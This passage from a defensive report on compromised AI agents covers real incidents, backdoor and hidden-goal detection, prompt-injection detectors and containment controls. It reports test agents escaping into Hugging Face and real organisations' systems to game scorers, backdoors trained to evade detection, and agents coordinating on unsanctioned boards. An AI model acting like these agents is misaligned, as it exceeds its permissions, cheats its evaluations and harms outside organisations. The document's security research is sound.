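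The copies of Claude Code belonged to the victims, and the change would take effect again whenever somebody started the program, so the case meets the criteria of ownership and persistence. But the altered setting works like an entry in a computer's list of startup programs. The model doesn't have to read the attacker's text or choose anything, so even one that resisted every prompt injection would presumably not have helped. SOMBERMEME is a backdoor in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer, which suggests that people direct what happens after the download.

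A second case may come closer. Since April 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP has used a program called DUSTMAKER to steal credentials from systems that build software. Google told The Hacker News that DUSTMAKER also poisons the workspaces of AI assistants, which the group's earlier program did not do. This could mean planting text for the model to follow or changing settings that the harness executes, but The Hacker News doesn't specify which. Google says the program's overall purpose is to steal credentials for extortion. Nothing in that account suggests that an assistant went on to pursue the theft by methods of its own.

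The count of malicious extensions is clearer. Researchers who examined 98,380 agent extensions in 2026 confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about 1 in 630. This figure covers available extensions and does not show how many agents installed the malicious ones or what those agents did next. An extension can steal a password with ordinary code as soon as it runs, without affecting the model's later choices. Matsuoka warns that a malicious program, a planted instruction and a backdoored model can all leave the same record of tool use, although investigators need different evidence to establish each one.

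None of these reports identifies a backdoored model in use at a victim's company, or an agent that worked for an outsider because of a memory the outsider had planted. Rehberger attacked ChatGPT's memory as a research demonstration, and bandcampro's memory file was in his own agent.

### Intrusions without an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on a benchmark of hacking tasks when some of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that both companies regard the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR investigated separately and concluded in an August report that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

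Accounts of the dates differ. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, which fits SC Media's report that the campaign lasted about 108 hours. Other accounts date the attack to 11–13 July. They may be counting only the later part, since SC Media says the agents gained wider access on 11 and 12 July. The files that its analysts studied cover less than nine hours of those two days.

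The intrusion is good evidence that current models can work towards a goal for days without anyone choosing their steps. The recovered actions average about 160 an hour, though many agents were working at once. METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* describes a podcast whose host said that researchers removed a forum the models had built and later found that the models had built another.

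But the agents were not compromised in the sense used here, because no attacker had planted the objective in their weights, memory or instructions. OpenAI had given them a test, and they pursued it in ways OpenAI had not intended, including hacking Hugging Face.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which models taking part in a hacking exercise run by another company accessed real organisations' systems. The instructions described the exercise as an offline simulation, but it had a live internet connection, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that one model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems.

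Publishing a package can extend an agent's effects beyond the end of its session, because other people's machines may download and run it. But the package is a program, and nothing in the reported incident suggests that it carried the model or its goal. Again, no outsider had compromised the model. Its task came from the exercise, and it may have mistaken real systems for part of that exercise. IBM's account gives some support for this, since Anthropic said its latest model stopped pursuing its target after recognising that it had reached the real internet. If mistaken belief explains the other models' behaviour, we can learn less from the incidents about what a model would do for an intruder.

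NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how agents from separate test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute used a shared code repository as a message board, where they left one another instructions and credentials. One agent wrote rules for the others to follow. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of an alert on 28 July. The agents themselves had stored the instructions outside their sessions, which is where an attacker would want to put them.

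Siddik treats the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts as preliminary because they come from organisations involved in the incidents. He also warns against merging them into a single story, since the environments, technical paths and consequences differed.

### The cases against the four tests

In this table, "no attacker" means a system's owner or its testers set the objective. "Unclear" means the published accounts described above don't settle the question.

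| Case | Ownership: did an attacker turn a victim's system? | Persistence | No direction | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent captured by Symantec | No, it sought stolen models | Intended | Intended | Unclear |
| Operation Snowball | No | Yes, in the attacker's own agent | Mostly | Yes |
| Bandcampro's Gemini agent | No | Yes, in the attacker's own agent | No, he set the tasks | Yes, when fixing faults |
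| Unit 42's campaign with 460 targets | No | Unclear | In part | Yes, until a person took over |
| ARTEX, Cairn and other fast intrusions | No | Unclear | In part | Yes, according to Google |
| exploit_agent | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Altered Claude Code settings | Yes | Yes | Only for the download | No |
| Workspaces poisoned by DUSTMAKER | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 157 malicious extensions | Yes, if installed | Yes, while installed | Unclear | Unclear |
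| Hugging Face intrusion | No attacker | Yes, for days | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's published package | No attacker | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| AI Security Institute's tests | No attacker | Instructions passed between runs | Yes | Unclear |

No case in the table has a clear "yes" in all four columns, though each column has at least one. The cases with the best evidence of adaptation do not meet the ownership criterion, and the best-documented case of tampering with a victim's tool involved no adaptation.

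### Why the parts do not add up

Attackers have altered a victim's coding agent, other agents have worked for days without direction, and others have got round obstacles. Combining these rows does not show that a subverted system has done all three. Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step of an attack as a controlled experiment, an observation of a real product, a confirmed incident or a hypothesis. Under his rule about attack chains, which applies to real incidents as well as experiments, several confirmed incidents that each cover part of an attack do not make the whole attack a confirmed incident. Confirming the whole attack takes one real case that includes all the defining steps, with enough evidence to tell whether the model, its context, the harness or ordinary code was responsible.

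A little probability shows how much the missing case matters. Let *p* be the share of agents that would keep a planted goal, and *q* the share that could get round an obstacle. The share that would do both lies between two limits:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

If *p* is 60% and *q* is 50%, the share of cases with both properties could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and if *p* is 40% instead, it could be zero. Multiplying *p* by *q* assumes that the two properties are independent, which separate studies of each property can't test.

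These properties may not be independent in practice. Attackers choose models that suit them. The FBI found that ARTEX's operators mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because these showed no observable guardrails when the operators described the work as penetration testing. A company chooses its coding agent's model for other reasons, and that model may keep a planted goal but refuse to bypass a security control. The properties could also reinforce each other, since a subverted agent already has permissions that the ARTEX agents had to steal.

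Matsuoka looked for a sequence that begins with a dormant rule and ends in destruction that the owners fail to contain or reverse. This sequence also differs from the four tests, because it doesn't require the agent to adapt. His review, which ended on 5 August 2026, found no complete case, and none of the incidents described here that came to light between then and late November is one. The altered Claude Code settings are the closest to a dormant implant, but they led to a conventional intrusion into particular companies.

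Investigators have not been looking in the right places, so the absence of a complete case is weaker evidence that none has occurred. Malbear found an open directory, Google found an exposed server, and the attackers Symantec observed sent their instructions to a decoy. Discoveries like these depend on attackers running their own agents and making mistakes with them. Investigators using the same methods would be much less likely to find a false policy in the notes of a company's coding agent, because the attacker has no server to leave exposed and each misplaced key looks like careless programming.

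## How can a compromised system be detected?

An owner can look for a compromise in the model, the text and settings that the harness stores, the messages going in and out, and the agent's actions. A clean result in one place is weak evidence about the others. Even a perfect model scanner would find nothing wrong with the software company's coding agent, because the false policy about access keys is in the agent's notes and its weights are unchanged from the developer's release.

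### Searching a model for its trigger

Testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger are unlikely to stumble on it. Trigger reconstruction tries to recover it from the model instead. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three differences between backdoored and clean models:

- Backdoored models memorise the poisoned training examples unusually well. When the scanner prompts a model with special markers from its chat format, the model tends to produce fragments of those examples, which may include the trigger.
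- A trigger takes over the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. The output also becomes much more predictable.
- Incomplete or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner only has to get close.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It doesn't need to know what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoored models and, as Matsuoka reports, flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

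The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can reach a model only through a provider's service can't scan it. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Microsoft found it harder to reconstruct triggers that lead to varied output, such as insecure code written to suit each request. The hidden-command backdoors described earlier are therefore the easiest to find, while a secret loyalty, which has no fixed trigger phrase or reply, is probably among the hardest.

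A search can also get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent with 7 billion parameters. The strings the method ranked highest resembled the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could still use those strings as the starting point for a further search.

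#### Reading the weights without running the model

A suspect model might misbehave when it is run for a scan. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that instead compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from. For each token *t* in the vocabulary, the method calculates a score *s(t)* for how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on that token.

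The raw scores are almost useless, because all fine-tuning of a given model tends to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each score is by comparison with several clean fine-tuned versions:

z(t) = (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the average and standard deviation of the token's score across the clean versions. Khilar fixed the procedure before building the test backdoors. On two small models, one with 360 million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary cases.

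Khilar then trained backdoored models to keep this score low. The method recovered none of their triggers, although the backdoors still worked every time. The test covered only two models at each setting, but it shows that the 14 out of 14 result reflects performance against attackers who don't know about the method.

Detection can also be harder in larger models. Khilar cites earlier work that used weights to distinguish poisoned adapters from clean ones. The method's AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 0.50.

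Cryptographers have proved that, for some networks, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will detect. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that if the attacker instead has to teach the backdoor through poisoned examples, an investigator with the weights should be able to reconstruct the trigger, because ordinary training could learn it from data. If Kaneko is right, the proofs have little bearing on the backdoors in the experiments described earlier, but they would still apply to a supplier able to construct the weights directly.

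#### Activation probes

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a particular text. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In the simplest kind, researchers collect activations from normal and harmful behaviour and find a list of weights *w* that separates the two. The probe then scores each new set of activations *h*:

score = w · h + b

A probe raises an alarm when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Trigger reconstruction can examine a model before anyone uses it, but a probe monitors the model as it runs and cannot detect a backdoor until the trigger appears. It may then detect the backdoor as it activates, even if nobody has guessed the trigger.

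Matsuoka reports that probes have distinguished the two states of sleeper agents with an AUC above 99%. AUC measures how well the probes' scores separate the two states, but the number of false alarms still depends on the threshold. Researchers had also planted these backdoors themselves. A probe might well miss a clean model that is obeying a poisoned note, because the model has no backdoor to trigger and may process the note like any other company policy.

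### Auditing for a hidden goal

A hidden objective may have no trigger phrase to reconstruct. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data, questioning the model and analysing its activations. The fourth team failed. It had neither the weights nor the training data, which most companies that buy access to a model also lack.

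Testing on one model gives only weak evidence about which detection methods work best, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56. Each is a version of a 70-billion-parameter model with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

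The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read activations helped with some models but did worse overall. Steering the suspect model's activations towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

The training method mattered as much as the tool. When the suspect models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. Its advantage was modest for models that had learned from demonstrations, and largely disappeared when those models also received the stronger training against confessing. An attacker can choose the training method, so the average over all 56 models may overstate an investigator's chance of success.

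The scoring is also generous. The investigator knew that every model had something hidden in it, so the experiment could not measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a clean model. A company auditing a model it has just downloaded would not know whether there was anything to find, and would find it hard to act on ten different guesses.

### Checking memory and settings

Stored text is easier to inspect than weights because people can read it. An owner can compare start-up files, tool descriptions and settings, which seldom change, with a copy known to be good. This finds malicious changes even if nobody yet understands their purpose. Matsuoka describes malware that spread through about 323 software packages in May 2026 and added start-up commands to the settings of coding agents. A file comparison would reveal those commands, which a scan of the model would miss.

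Comparing the system with a "good" copy fails if that copy already contains the implant, as it would if the company installed a malicious extension on the first day. The comparison also works poorly for memory, which is supposed to change in every session. For memory, it is more useful to check whether an entry's source fits its content. A note about company policy is suspicious if it came from an outsider's bug report, even if it sounds reasonable. But a memory system that rewrites and merges entries may discard their sources, leaving investigators with only the wording to examine.

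Asking the agent a few test questions is a poor substitute for this record. *Visual Inception* (2026), a study of memory poisoning in agents that make recommendations, defines a sleeper memory partly as one that is unlikely to be retrieved for unrelated requests, so questions about holidays would probably not bring back a poisoned entry about payments. The study's attacks also used images, which a search of the stored text would miss.

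### Scanning messages

Prompt-injection detectors are classifiers that compare incoming text with the attacks and harmless messages in their training data. They can stop an attack before it reaches the model if it resembles attacks in that data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) discusses evidence that the usual tests exaggerate how well these detectors work. Researchers often split one collection of messages into training and test sets, so a detector can score well by learning quirks of that collection. Scores fall by several points when the test messages come from a different collection, and several commercial detectors fail on instructions hidden inside documents.

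A detector's accuracy also depends on the subject of the text. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector built on the small language model DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks written in programming vocabulary. On legal text it caught nearly all attacks, but it also blocked more legitimate requests. The company's coding agent constantly reads programming text, so a detector's average score over general text would be a poor measure of how well it protects that agent.

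Cohen and colleagues built a more specialised detector, Virtual Donkey, for their Morris II email worm. Because the worm has to copy itself into the assistant's reply, the detector compares each reply with the stored emails that the assistant retrieved while writing it. According to the blog post *morris ii rag poisoning at ecosystem scale*, it uses standard measures of text overlap and blocks the reply if the overlap is too high. This doesn't require interpreting the text or identifying the harm the worm is meant to do.

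The reported true-positive rate is 1.0, meaning that it caught every worm in the test, and the false-positive rate is 0.015, meaning that it wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. Those figures sound close to perfect, but their practical meaning depends on how rare worms are. Suppose one message in 10,000 is malicious. The detector catches that one, and it also flags 1.5% of the other 9,999, which is about 150. If *b* is the share of messages that are malicious, the probability that an alarm is real is:

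P(malicious | alarm) = (1.0 × b) / (1.0 × b + 0.015 × (1 − b))

| Malicious messages | Real alarms per 10,000 messages | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 149 | 40% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 135 | 88% |

In normal times, someone who checked every alarm would find about 150 harmless replies for each worm and would probably stop checking carefully. The same detector would be very useful during an outbreak. If one message in 10,000 is malicious, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real.

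Both rates depend on where Virtual Donkey is used and which attacks it faces. It would probably raise more false alarms in an office whose staff often quote contracts or forward long messages, and its true-positive rate depends on the attacks in the test. Cohen and colleagues report that it also worked on worms unlike those they used to develop it, which is encouraging, but an attacker can study the published detector before writing a new worm. Khilar's experiment shows how far a perfect score can fall when that happens. Even without such an attacker, the detector could miss a worm like AgentWorm, which models paraphrased and which sometimes spread as only a link. It would also miss the false policy in the coding agent's notes, because that implant doesn't need to copy itself.

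Brodt and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat prompt injection as a problem that a sufficiently accurate classifier will solve. A classifier checks messages as they arrive, and does not check the memory left behind by a malicious message it misses.

### Watching what the agent does

Security software usually looks for actions that match known attacks or differ from an account's past behaviour. An intruder often has to scan the network, guess passwords or log in from an unfamiliar machine, and each of these leaves a record. A subverted agent can skip these steps because it already has an account and edits the same files every day. If the agent was compromised before monitoring began, the record of its normal behaviour includes what it does for the attacker.

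Comparing the agent's actions with the request it was working on is more promising. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. The experts' preferred signs were an agent doing far more than its task requires and one using very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. If an employee asks the coding agent to change the colour of a button and it opens the file of payment keys, the mismatch is obvious. But if it misplaces a key while adding a payment provider, the action fits the request. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their framework on real incidents.

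They emphasize network traffic to inference providers, the companies that run large models for others, even more. An agent that depends on a provider's model has to contact the provider at every step. This traffic could expose an attacker-supplied agent on a machine that has no reason to use AI, but it may not reveal that the company's coding agent has been compromised, because that agent normally contacts its provider all day. A worm that runs its own model, as the Toronto worm is designed to, doesn't contact a provider.

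An agent's tool calls reveal more than its replies. The backdoored agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built never mentioned their uploads to the user, but the harness has to carry out every upload, so it can record them. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that monitoring tool calls caught the attack, as did auditing the weights and sampling the model's answers with extra randomness. An upload to an unknown address is fairly conspicuous, but the outsider in the coding-agent example doesn't need one, because the keys go into a repository the outsider can already read.

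In such cases, the company may do better to look for the result, a misplaced key. A scanner that searches new code will find one whether the cause was an attacker, a bad habit from training or a programmer's mistake. The company could also leave decoy keys that give no access where the agent will find them, and raise an alarm if anyone tries to use one. This would detect the outsider rather than the agent, but it would show that someone had received the leaked key.

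#### Traces from real intrusions

The clearest traces so far come from agents that attackers ran themselves and, in the Hugging Face intrusion, from agents taking a test. Some of this evidence came from carelessness. In the campaign against more than 460 targets, the attacker's agent started a file server in its home directory, which exposed its full set of tools to Unit 42, according to the security vendor ShieldCortex. The agents in the ten-hour breach used more than 50 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods, according to OffSeq's summary of the investigation by Cruz and colleagues. Using so many techniques gave the victim more chances to detect the breach.

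Siddik recounts that the Hugging Face agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes and kept moving their command and control between public services. Blocking one address would have achieved little, and traffic to a popular public service doesn't look suspicious by itself, but the volume and pattern of activity were unusual.

Investigators reportedly used language models to reconstruct the intrusion in hours. However, commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands and command-and-control files, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish people responding to an attack from people planning one. An organisation that expects to use AI in an investigation should check beforehand whether its model will analyse this kind of evidence.

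None of these traces came from a subverted system doing its ordinary job. An intruder's agent has to explore and often fails, so it leaves many traces. A company's own coding agent, if subverted, might leave only one misplaced key in a month of good work.

### Finding which part is responsible

Suppose the scanner finds an access key in the company's code, and the log shows that the coding agent put it there. The same log entry could result from a backdoor in the agent's weights, a poisoned memory or an instruction in a document it had just read.

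An investigator can tell them apart by replaying the event in isolation and changing one component at a time. This requires copies of the model, memory, settings and everything that was in the context when the agent acted. The table gives the results to expect when a single component is responsible.

| Replay | Backdoor in the weights | Poisoned memory | Single injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Action recurs | Action recurs | Action recurs |
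| Trusted model in place of the suspect one | Stops | Usually recurs | Usually recurs |
| Memory restored to a clean version | Recurs | Stops | Recurs |
| Latest outside message removed | Stops if the message held the trigger | Stops if the message caused the retrieval | Stops |
| New session without the message | Recurs if the trigger appears elsewhere | Recurs when a request retrieves the entry | Stops |

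Removing the message can stop the action in all three cases, so that test alone is misleading. Only the other replays can show whether the message contained the attacker's instruction or just activated something already in the system. The trusted model should be as similar as possible to the suspect one, because a different model might refuse the instruction for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

*Visual Inception* gives a formula for the influence of one memory. Let M be the whole memory, *m* one entry and Q the range of requests. The influence of *m* is the difference that its removal makes to how often the agent pursues the attacker's goal:

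Δ(m) = P(attacker's goal | Q, M) − P(attacker's goal | Q, M without m)

A large positive value means the entry contributes to the action. A value near zero doesn't show that the entry is harmless, because the memory may contain copies of it, as it did in *MemoryDojo*. If two entries can each produce the action on their own, removing only one changes nothing, and both appear harmless. An investigator should therefore also remove groups of related entries.

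A model's answers vary between runs, so one replay is weak evidence. In *MemoryDojo*, agents using one memory system acted on the first version of the planted text in 23% of the cases where they retrieved it. At that rate, ten replays with the poisoned entry still in place would all look clean about 7% of the time (0.77¹⁰). Twelve replays would bring that chance below 5%, and the investigator needs a similar number for each component changed.

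Sometimes two components are jointly responsible. Matsuoka describes hybrid implants, in which a weak tendency in the weights produces the action only when combined with a particular memory. Replacing either the model or the memory then stops the action, so an investigator who tried only one replacement would wrongly blame that component alone. Testing every combination of the original and clean versions of the model, memory and message takes eight sets of replays, which is tedious but practical for an automated test.

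A single injection is the hardest to prove afterwards, because the harness may have discarded the context and the attacker may have changed the web page since. If checks of the model and memory find nothing wrong, an injection becomes the most likely explanation, but only by elimination. Investigators also rarely prove a backdoor in the weights, because that requires evidence about the model itself, and a suspicious action isn't enough. As of August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public case in which investigators confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model.

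## How can it be stopped and cleaned?

An owner can usually stop a compromised learning system quickly, because it runs on the owner's machines and uses permissions that the owner can withdraw. Cleaning it takes longer, because the attacker's objective may also be in backups, shared settings and other agents' memories, and the system can pick it up again from any of these.

### Why cutting the connection may not be enough

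Defenders can disable many botnets by taking over the command-and-control server, but the company's coding agent doesn't use one. If the company blocked the outsider's network address, the agent would keep misplacing keys because the false policy is in its notes. The outsider could then read the keys from another address.

An agent that depends on outside connections may find new ones. Matsuoka recounts that the Hugging Face agents switched to another channel when one failed.

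Switching off one copy may not help much either. The Toronto worm's copies act independently, and its design lets them run the model on several captured machines, so the worm has no single point of control whose removal would end the attack, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*.

Cutting connections can make things worse. Matsuoka describes Shai-Hulud 2.0, a conventional worm that analysts found in 796 software packages in November 2025. It spread without a central server, and its code could shred the user's files if it failed both to spread and to send out stolen data. A defender who blocked the network while the worm was running might have triggered the shredding. An attacker could plant a similar instruction in an agent, so it is safer to stop the agent before cutting its connections, or at the same moment.

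### What every compromised system needs

A compromised system that can operate without its attacker still needs permission to act, a target it can reach, computing power to run its model, and somewhere to store the attacker's objective. The company provides all of these to its coding agent, so the company can take them away.

Pausing the model removes its computing power and stops everything, including the work the company wants done, so owners look for something narrower to remove. Zha and Wang tried this by changing the permissions in one of their three agent frameworks. Disabling messaging kept the attacker's text from spreading but left it in the agent's files, while disabling file writing let it spread but kept it from lasting. Only a minimal set of permissions prevented both, but it also kept the agent from doing its legitimate work.

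The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires, and the coding agent rarely needs real access keys. It could write and test payment code with dummy keys, while a separate program inserted the real ones when the product ran. A planted note could then make the agent misplace only dummy keys.

These limits work only if software outside the model enforces them. A list of forbidden actions in the agent's instructions is only text, and the attacker's text may override it. Matsuoka adds that the outside check has to cover every path to an action, including extensions, start-up commands and automatic retries, because a compromised agent can use any path the check misses.

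The Hugging Face intrusion provides some evidence that outside checks can work. The agents gained permission to write to part of the company's source code, then proposed a change meant to make its automatic build system search for more credentials. Rules about what the build system could execute blocked the attempt. The agents had already worked around many other obstacles, so this was a harder test than most laboratory defences face.

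### Finding what every route has in common

Matsuoka applies similar reasoning to a much larger attack, in which many agents carry a dormant rule and eventually destroy data across an organisation or beyond. He looks for cut sets, which are groups of conditions whose removal blocks every route to that outcome. A cut set is minimal if leaving out any condition makes it fail.

All routes share six conditions. The last column of the table gives examples of controls that would remove each one.

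| Condition | What it means | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | The agents contain the attacker's rule | Check the origin of models, extensions and memories |
| Dormancy | The rule survives until the attack needs it | Discard changes after each session |
| Trigger | Something activates the rule | Keep outside text away from the agents |
| Authority | The harness lets the agents take the harmful action | Check each action in separate software |
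| Reachable target | The agents can alter something valuable | Make important data read-only |
| Failed recovery | The owners cannot contain or reverse the damage | Keep backups that the agents' credentials cannot reach |

The attack also has to reach many systems. It can do so through a compromised release that they all install, through poisoning after they are in use, or through a worm. An attacker who uses either of the first two methods must also deliver a trigger to all the systems, whereas a worm brings its own. Let C stand for the six shared conditions together. R_I means that a compromised release reaches enough systems, R_S that later poisoning does, R_T that the trigger does and R_P that agents infect enough of their peers. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", large-scale damage requires:

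C ∧ [(R_I ∧ R_T) ∨ (R_S ∧ R_T) ∨ R_P]

C requires all six of its conditions, so reliably removing any one of them stops every route. If the owners can't do that, they have to make the bracketed expression false. This requires stopping agents from infecting one another (R_P), and also blocking either the trigger's delivery (R_T) or both compromised releases (R_I) and later poisoning (R_S).

Scanning released models is not enough. A perfect scanner removes R_I from the formula, but the attacker can still poison the systems later or use a worm. The company's agent could pass the scan on the day it is installed and pick up the false convention from a bug report the following month.

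Some of the six conditions are more practical to remove than others. Ruling out an implant or a trigger requires judging what a text or a set of weights might cause a model to do, and no current method does this reliably. Deciding whether a program may delete a backup is much simpler, and ordinary software can do it consistently. Matsuoka therefore favours controls on authority, targets and recovery. Good recovery keeps the first deletion from becoming permanent or spreading across the organisation, but doesn't prevent it.

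This is a single-author preprint, and its conclusions depend on the assumptions that controls work completely and that no unlisted route exists. Some of the result also follows from how Matsuoka defines the attack. Removing dormancy blocks an attack that has to wait, but it would not block a poisoned update that acted as soon as thousands of agents loaded it.

The formula also leaves out that controls sometimes fail. Suppose each control has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. An owner who relies on blocking releases, later poisoning and peer infection needs all three controls to hold, and the chance of that is 73% (0.9³). With two separate controls on authority, only one has to hold, and the chance of that is 99% (1 − 0.1²). These numbers are invented, and controls from one vendor may well share a flaw, but the example gives a reason to put several barriers in front of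 the same action.

Sometimes an attack fails by luck. In July 2025 an attacker inserted an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer coding extension. According to Matsuoka, Amazon found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running. The company revoked the credential the attacker had used and released a clean version.

### Warnings, command blocks and sandboxes

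In the AgentWorm experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of defence against the same attack, using four of their five models. Without any defence, the attack succeeded against these models 65% of the time.

The easiest defence was to write a warning into the agent's own instructions. The researchers took the wording from advice that OpenClaw users had published and tested three levels of warning, with 180 trials of each.

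| Warning | Full infections |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Be careful with links, outside commands and external actions | 55% |
| Also treat outside content as data and never as instructions | 53% |
| Also refuse outside requests to change the agent's own settings | 37% |

Even with the strongest warning, which described this attack almost exactly, more than a third of the attempts succeeded. Malicious extensions succeeded half the time. The researchers found from the logs that the model often had the warning and the attacker's text in the same file, gave them equal weight, and followed whichever contained the more specific steps.

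The researchers also did not rewrite these attacks to get past the warnings. Matsuoka cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and adapted their methods to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although many were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The 37% may therefore be lower than a determined attacker would achieve.

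Zhang and colleagues then tested two built-in OpenClaw controls that the model cannot override. One restricts or disables shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The other is a sandbox that runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any changed files when the session ends.

| Control | Text saved in start-up file | Harmful task ran | Text passed on | Full infection |
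|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Command restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Command restrictions left the worm almost as able to save and spread itself as before, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool that the restrictions don't cover. The agents still carried the worm and could have run a harmful task that needed no shell commands. A company that looked only at the last column would miss this difference, because the two controls seem equally good there.

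The sandbox result comes from 180 trials, five of each combination with each model. Zero successes in 180 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.7%. The mechanism is better evidence than the count, because changes made inside the container never reached the real start-up file, whatever the model did.

This protects a clean agent from acquiring that kind of implant. It wouldn't clean an agent whose real start-up file already contained the attacker's text, because the harness would load that file into every new session. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a program could escape through a flaw in the sandbox, but they did not test this.

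Few owners seem to use the sandbox. The researchers collected OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. Of the 82 they could read, none enabled the sandbox and three restricted commands. Fifty-one required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't help against text that arrives in a conversation the agent has already joined. Only 14 of the files came from active deployments, and people who publish their settings may not be typical, so the survey can't show how many of the 40,000 running copies are exposed. Low use would still be unsurprising, because OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default.

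### What isolation costs

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much useful work an agent loses in the sandbox, but some of the loss is clear from how the sandbox works. If it discards every changed file, it also discards the coding agent's new notes, and the team has to repeat its preferences in each session. The code has to leave the sandbox for the agent to be useful, and a misplaced key can leave with it.

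Brodt and colleagues rate how much each defence they review reduces usability. They give the highest rating to sandboxing the agent's actions and regularly resetting its memory, and a medium rating to limiting its tools step by step or asking a person to confirm important actions. They conclude that every defence able to prevent an attack outright significantly affects usability. These are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements.

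Few numbers are available. Matsuoka reports that CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data from controlling an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantee in place. Without a result for the same agent unprotected, we can't tell how much of the remaining 33% is due to the protection. Approvals also take time, and Zhang and colleagues found a complaint from one OpenClaw operator who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on them and eventually went back to an older version.

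Zha and Wang propose a way to avoid most of this cost. Their system, RTW-A, labels any file that contains text from an untrusted source, or text that a model wrote after reading such a source. It then refuses to load a labelled file into a model that still has the power to do serious harm:

labelled file ∧ model would read it ∧ dangerous permissions active ⇒ refuse

The system also locks the start-up settings, allows only structured entries into trusted memory and removes dangerous permissions after the model reads outside material. Zha and Wang prove that no worm can persist through files if the system checks every such read and never loses a label. They report that it blocked all their attacks on one framework without disrupting legitimate work, but have not yet published measurements of delays or tasks completed.

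The claim about legitimate work is hard to accept for a coding agent. The list of dangerous actions includes running shell commands, writing scripts and changing shared files. An agent that reads a customer's bug report would lose those permissions, which it needs to fix the bug. A person or program could inspect the report and remove the label, but would still have to decide whether a plausible sentence is an attack. RTW-A looks more practical for agents that mostly read, or for a pair of agents in which one reads reports and passes only a few fixed fields to the other.

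### Cleaning the coding agent

Suppose the company finds an access key in its code and uses the logs to trace it to the coding agent. The company doesn't yet know that the outsider planted the false convention six weeks ago, or even whether the fault is in the model, the memory or the settings. The order below largely follows Matsuoka's advice to contain the problem before diagnosing it.

The company starts by suspending the agent, along with its scheduled tasks and any automatic copying of its memory to other agents. It should freeze the agent's files rather than delete them, because they hold the evidence. If the agent keeps running, every session can save another summary containing the convention while staff are deleting the earlier ones.

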